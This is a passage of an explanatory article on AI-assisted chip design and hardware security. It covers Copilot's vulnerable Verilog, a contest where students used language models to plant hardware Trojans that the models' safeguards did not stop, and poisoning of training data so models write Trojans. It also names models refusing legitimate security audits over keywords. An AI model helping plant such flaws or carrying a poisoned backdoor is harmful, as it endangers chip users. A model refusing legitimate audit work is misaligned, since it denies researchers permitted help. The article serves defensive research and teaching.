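Park and colleagues argue that a careful human team relying on the same standard tests would have shipped the same bug, and that with a good enough check it no longer matters who wrote the design. Their argument is persuasive when there is a reference to check the design against. Their circuit implements a published standard that fixes the correct output for every input, and Design Conductor had Spike as its reference. But there was no published reference for the instruction set that Pearce and GPT-4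 invented, and there usually won't be one for a newcomer's original idea.

The project also supports Pearce's point about feedback. Claude succeeded at 71.6% of 232 logged tasks. Its success rate was 85% for documentation, but only 53% for synthesis and related optimisation and 50% for getting the circuit to work on the physical board. Park and colleagues think this is because the cause of a failure was often in the hardware, where Claude could not see it. One fault looked like an unreliable driver for months before it turned out to be in the circuit. These results come from a single project, in which the developer reviewed everything Claude produced and corrected about half of the outputs for which the logs record edits.

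### Is AI still worse than students?

The statement that "AI is worse" in the UNSW profile is the writer's wording, not a quotation from Pearce. It directly follows a sentence about wanting both students and AI to be able to design and secure hardware, so the comparison is presumably with students, but none of these studies compares the two.

Pearce's judgement of how well models write Verilog was already out of date in February 2026 or very soon became so. Few students could produce a processor layout in 12 hours, and models now score above 90% on exercises that resemble undergraduate coursework. The shortage of training data that he blamed may well persist, but models have become good at writing Verilog despite it. His warning about getting trapped has held up better, because the signature bug got past an experienced developer and the standard tests.

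The case for students is strongest in hands-on testing, because a student can probe a misbehaving board, whereas Claude had to rely on the developer's reports and the software's output. Some projects are narrowing that gap. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents loaded their processors onto an FPGA and used the measured performance to decide what to change next. A human still set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop.

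## Insecure and malicious hardware made with AI help

A chip can pass every test its designer ran and still have a security flaw that an attacker can exploit. When AI writes the hardware design, the model may introduce such a flaw by accident, or a person may use the model to plant one. A planted flaw, called a hardware Trojan, is harder to find because its author designed it to get past the tests.

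Insecure and malicious designs are worse in hardware than in software because the owner of a chip usually can't patch it. Firmware can sometimes work around a flaw by switching off the faulty feature, but it can't change the circuit. FPGAs are an exception because their owners can load a corrected design. A flawed chip also puts all the software on it at risk. UNSW's *Week 1* (2026), the notes for the first lecture of Pearce's hardware security course, points out that software security rests on a largely unspoken assumption that the hardware is trustworthy. Programmers assume that the processor runs only the instructions they give it and that the manufacturer built exactly the circuit it received.

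### Flaws that nobody meant to add

Pearce's second processor, QTcore-C1, has a small security feature. A common attack on processors is to put data into memory and then make the processor run it as a program. QTcore-C1 guards against this by dividing its memory into sixteen segments, each with a setting that allows or forbids execution. In one test program, execution is forbidden in segment 15, and the program jumps to address 241 in that segment, which should make the processor halt.

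If it does, the test has shown that one route into segment 15 is closed. A program might still get in by running on from the end of segment 14 without jumping, or by first changing the setting. Even a complete test of jumps alone would need nearly 17 million cases, because an 8-bit address has 256 possible values and the sixteen settings have 65,536 combinations. A single test can therefore show that a processor is able to do something, but not that nobody can make it misbehave.

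A smaller example comes from Ahmad, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models*, a paper that Pearce co-wrote. Only user 4 is supposed to be able to write to this register:

```verilog
data_out = (grant_access) ? data_in : data_out;
grant_access = (usr_id == 3'h4) ? 1'b1 : 1'b0;
```

The `=` again makes the lines take effect in order, so the circuit uses the permission left over from the previous clock tick to allow or block the write, and only then checks who the user is. The circuit seems to work because user 4 can write after a one-tick delay, but whoever comes directly after user 4 can also write for one tick. Swapping the two lines prevents this.

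The team asked several models to repair this circuit. A version of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex repeated the two lines unchanged in one answer. That answer passed the functional test but failed the security test.

### Copilot in 2021

*Asleep at the Keyboard* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the first measurements of how often a model writes such flaws. The team tested a preview version of GitHub Copilot, a tool based on Codex that suggests code as a programmer types. They wrote 89 unfinished pieces of code in which a naive completion could be insecure, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 usable programs were vulnerable.

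Eighteen of the 89 tasks were in Verilog, which the team included because it was rarer in Copilot's training data. Copilot had trouble writing valid Verilog. Only 198 of a possible 450 completions were distinct and compiled, and one task produced none. Of those 198 programs, 56 (28%) were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in seven of the 18 tasks. This matters most for novices, who may be more likely to accept that suggestion.

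The share of vulnerable programs depended heavily on the type of flaw. In tasks where a debug mode might override the lock on a protected register, 16 of 42 programs were vulnerable, compared with 2 of 41 in tasks about circuits that step through a series of states.

The overall rate for Verilog is lower than for C (50%) or Python (38%), but we can't conclude that Copilot was better at writing secure hardware code. The tasks involved different weaknesses, and the team didn't check whether any of the circuits worked. They looked for only one kind of flaw in each task, so some of the "safe" programs may have had others. But they chose tasks where mistakes were easy to make, so the rate in everyday design work may have been lower.

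In February 2026, Pearce told UNSW that the code from early versions of Copilot was "pretty bad". That description fits the 40% figure better than the Verilog results, since *Asleep at the Keyboard* says that Copilot did relatively well at avoiding the hardware weaknesses. Both the remark and the paper concern a 2021 product, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

One result from the Python tasks may be less dated. None of Copilot's 18 completions was vulnerable when the file already contained a safe database query, but 17 of 18 were when the existing query was unsafe. (Copilot produced 11 vulnerable programs out of 24 when the file named Pearce as its author, and 4 out of 25 when it named a well-known Python developer, but these samples are too small to support a firm conclusion.) If models treat Verilog the same way, an engineer who uses one to extend an insecure design will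 tend to get code that is also insecure.

GitHub advertised Copilot as an "AI pair programmer". Two years later, in *Bugs Begin, Bugs Begone*, the slides for a talk on code security, Pearce (2023) was still asking what engineers would need before they could have real AI pair programmers.

### The AI Hardware Attack Challenge

The best-known evidence on deliberate flaws comes from the AI Hardware Attack Challenge, a student contest at CSAW, NYU's annual cybersecurity event. *Lowering the Bar* (Blocklove, Pearce and Karri, IEEE Security & Privacy, 2025) reports on two years of entries.

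Under the 2023 rules of CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge*, contestants chose an open-source chip design and used generative AI to add a vulnerability to it. They had to demonstrate its effect, at least in simulation, and submit all their conversations with the model. The judges gave more points for severe, well-hidden flaws in widely used designs, and for having the AI do more of the work. One prize was a free place on an Efabless shuttle, so the winners could have had their sabotaged design manufactured, much as Pearce had QTcore-C1 manufactured.

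The most effective entries were automated tools that needed very little human oversight, according to NYU Tandon's release on the paper. Some of the flaws let attackers read or write memory they shouldn't have had access to, while others leaked encryption keys or crashed the system. Two entries came from undergraduate teams who knew very little about chip design or security, and standard scoring systems rated the flaws in both as medium to high severity. The models' built-in safeguards did not stop the teams from creating any of these flaws.

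The paper concludes that LLMs can help novices as well as experts plant hardware Trojans, an unwelcome counterpart to the argument that LLMs open chip design to more people. The undergraduates' results are good evidence that a novice can do this with an LLM, but weaker evidence of how much easier LLMs make it, because every team had to use AI and there was no comparison group without it. The release also doesn't include the number of teams that tried and failed.

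NYU Tandon's short news item *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* and the Brooklyn Eagle's article of the same title (2025) call the Trojans "undetectable". The full release calls them "hard-to-detect", which is much more reasonable, because a contestant can show that a Trojan got past particular tests and scanners, but not that it would get past all of them.

The contest has since become more standardised. The organisers set the tasks themselves for the 2025 edition, described in CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack* (2025). In the first task, everyone attacked a circuit for AES, a widely used encryption standard, at three levels of difficulty. A team from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur won, and a team from UNSW came second.

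### What the contest can't show about supply chains

The contestants started with the complete source code of a chip and permission to change it, which a real attacker would have to work hard to get. They also told the judges in their reports what they had done. An attacker tampering with a commercial chip has to get the change into the product unnoticed, and the contest didn't test that.

An attacker could try to tamper with a chip at many points in its supply chain. UNSW's lecture notes describe a chip designed in one country from circuit blocks bought from several vendors, manufactured in another country, and packaged and tested somewhere else. An attacker working for one of the block vendors could edit Verilog, as the contestants did. One working at the factory would have the finished layout, so skill at editing Verilog would be of little use. The contest results therefore apply mainly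 to the early part of the supply chain, and to open-source projects that accept contributions from strangers. Even there, the contest did not include the reviewers who would have to approve the change.

Blocklove says in the release that the researchers are "getting ahead of problems that don't exist in the real world yet". This seems right for Trojans written with AI, but people have already tampered with hardware in other ways. UNSW's *Week 7* (2026), another set of notes from Pearce's course, describes counterfeit Cisco equipment with an added chip that bypassed authentication checks. That was a change to a circuit board rather than to the design of a chip, and adding a part to a board doesn't require a language model.

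AI may also let attackers target a chip design without access to the victim's company. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, an August 2026 survey by Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, discusses attacks on the data that models learn from. If someone plants bad examples in public hardware code and a developer later trains a model on them, the model may write Trojans or inferior circuits for designers who meant no harm. The code is valid and can pass ordinary functional tests. The survey describes one defence that reduced the attack's success rate to 33% and another that reduced it to nearly zero.

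### Guardrails

*Lowering the Bar* calls for better guardrails on LLMs and says there is a "major need" for better verification and security analysis tools. Better tools look more promising than better guardrails.

Guardrails have a particular problem in this field because defenders and attackers discuss the same things. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, a May survey by Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026), describes HarmChip, a benchmark covering 120 hardware threats. The models tested on it often refused legitimate work, such as security audits, if the request contained a word like "Trojan", yet complied with harmful requests. Guardrails like these would hinder Pearce's research and teaching without doing much to stop an attacker.

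A company's guardrails also cannot control models that people download and run themselves. NYU Tandon warns in its release that specialised open-source models could be even better at producing hardware attacks. A good checking tool, by contrast, is useful whichever model wrote the flaw and whether or not the designer intended it.

### Repairing and finding flaws

Pearce was working on such tools before the first contest. For the 2023 repair paper, Ahmad and colleagues collected ten security bugs, including the register that gives the wrong user access. They asked four models for a total of 20,000 repairs, with varying amounts of guidance. About 32% (6,376) passed both the functional and the security tests. Each of the three OpenAI models fixed every bug at least once, while an open-source model fixed seven.

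With the best settings for each bug, the success rate was 100% for nine bugs and 85% for the tenth. The team picked those settings after seeing the results, which inflates the figures. The models also had help that a designer might not be able to give. The team supplied the location of seven bugs, a scanning tool found the other three, and most prompts described what was wrong. So the experiment shows that LLMs in 2023 could write a fix for a bug that had already been found.

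*LASHED* (Ahmad, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) combines an LLM with conventional tools to find security flaws in hardware code. The LLM first picks out the signals that matter for security, such as passwords and the bits that lock a register. The conventional tools then check how the code treats those signals, either by looking for suspicious patterns or by trying to prove mathematically that a rule always holds. Finally, the LLM reviews the warnings, discards the ones that seem harmless and explains the rest.

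The team ran LASHED on four open-source chip designs with two OpenAI models from 2024, looking for five kinds of weakness. Over all the runs, 277 of 545 warnings (51%) pointed to plausible security problems. With the better model and the fullest instructions, 35 of 40 warnings were plausible (87.5%, the headline figure). Results varied widely by weakness. All 45 warnings about access to debug ports were plausible, but only 15 of the 53 warnings about lock bits that could change when they shouldn't were plausible, because the LLM kept choosing the wrong signals.

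One flaw LASHED caught was in a password check that used only 32 bits of the secret and filled the rest with zeros. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible passwords, few enough for a computer to try them all. The LLM flagged the right line, but its explanation described the padding as 60 zeros instead of 60 bytes of zeros.

A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how many flaws the four designs contain, so the team couldn't calculate how many LASHED missed. If 35 of a tool's 40 warnings are correct, engineers won't waste much time on false alarms, but the tool could still have missed a hundred other flaws. The team also judged the warnings by eye and acknowledges that some judgements may be wrong.

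### How well Trojan detection works

The two 2026 surveys report seemingly contradictory results for Trojans. The detector TrojanLoC achieved an F1 score of 99% at identifying the parts of a design that contained Trojans. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of Trojans the detector catches.) But Trojans generated by TrojanGYM, a system for testing detectors, evaded a detector 83% of the time.

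The second result doesn't refute the first, because TrojanLoC analyses the text of the Verilog, while the detector TrojanGYM was tested against analysed a graph of the circuit. But TrojanLoC's score comes from a prepared dataset whose Trojans presumably weren't adapted to fool it. A real attacker who could get hold of the detector would try to fool it, so the 83% is the more worrying number.

Even a very accurate detector can waste engineers' time on a large design. OpenTitan, the open-source security chip, has 359 modules in the version used for LASHED. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean modules, it would raise three or four false alarms on a clean copy. Since nearly all real designs are presumably clean, most of the alarms engineers investigated would be false.

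Another approach is to assume that some Trojans will get through and limit what they can do. The August survey covers chips assembled from several smaller ones, called chiplets, which may come from different suppliers. Its preferred defence puts the chiplets on a trusted base that checks every message between them, which reduces performance by about 4%. Knechtel and colleagues also point out that nobody has yet adapted LLM security tools to these multi-supplier systems, where trust in the supply chain matters most.

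IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* (2026), organised by Blocklove, Karri and others but not Pearce, tested both attack and defence. That spring, student teams had a week to plant Trojans in an open-source design using generative AI. Two weeks after the start, they received the other teams' versions and had another week to find the Trojans and suggest repairs, again using AI. This format is more relevant to a chip company than a contest for attackers alone. Finding the Trojans was still easier than in real work in one important way, because every team knew that the designs it received contained them.

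### Pearce's teaching boards

Pearce has also worked on detecting Trojans on circuit boards, where they sit between chips and can alter the signals. The Week 7 notes describe a method from a 2022 paper of his. It sends a signal out and back along the same route many times and measures the total time. A Trojan that alters the signal adds a small delay to each trip, and the delays add up until they are measurable. The method is less suited to Trojans that only read signals.

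In Pearce's course, described in UNSW's *COMP6420 Hardware Security*, every student can use a board called the Hackster. It has an FPGA, two microcontrollers and a sensor that measures the FPGA's power use. A circuit can encrypt data correctly and still reveal its key through tiny changes in power use. A functional test of the Verilog wouldn't show this leak, but a student can measure it with the board. The board's design and software are open source, and one student in 2025 ran all the tools on an Android phone.

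According to UNSW's *Syllabus* (2026), the course includes five graded labs and a practical challenge in which students might have to extract a secret from a device or change a value inside it. Students must pass the challenge to pass the course. The course covers AI in hardware security in week 10, after students have spent most of the term attacking hardware.
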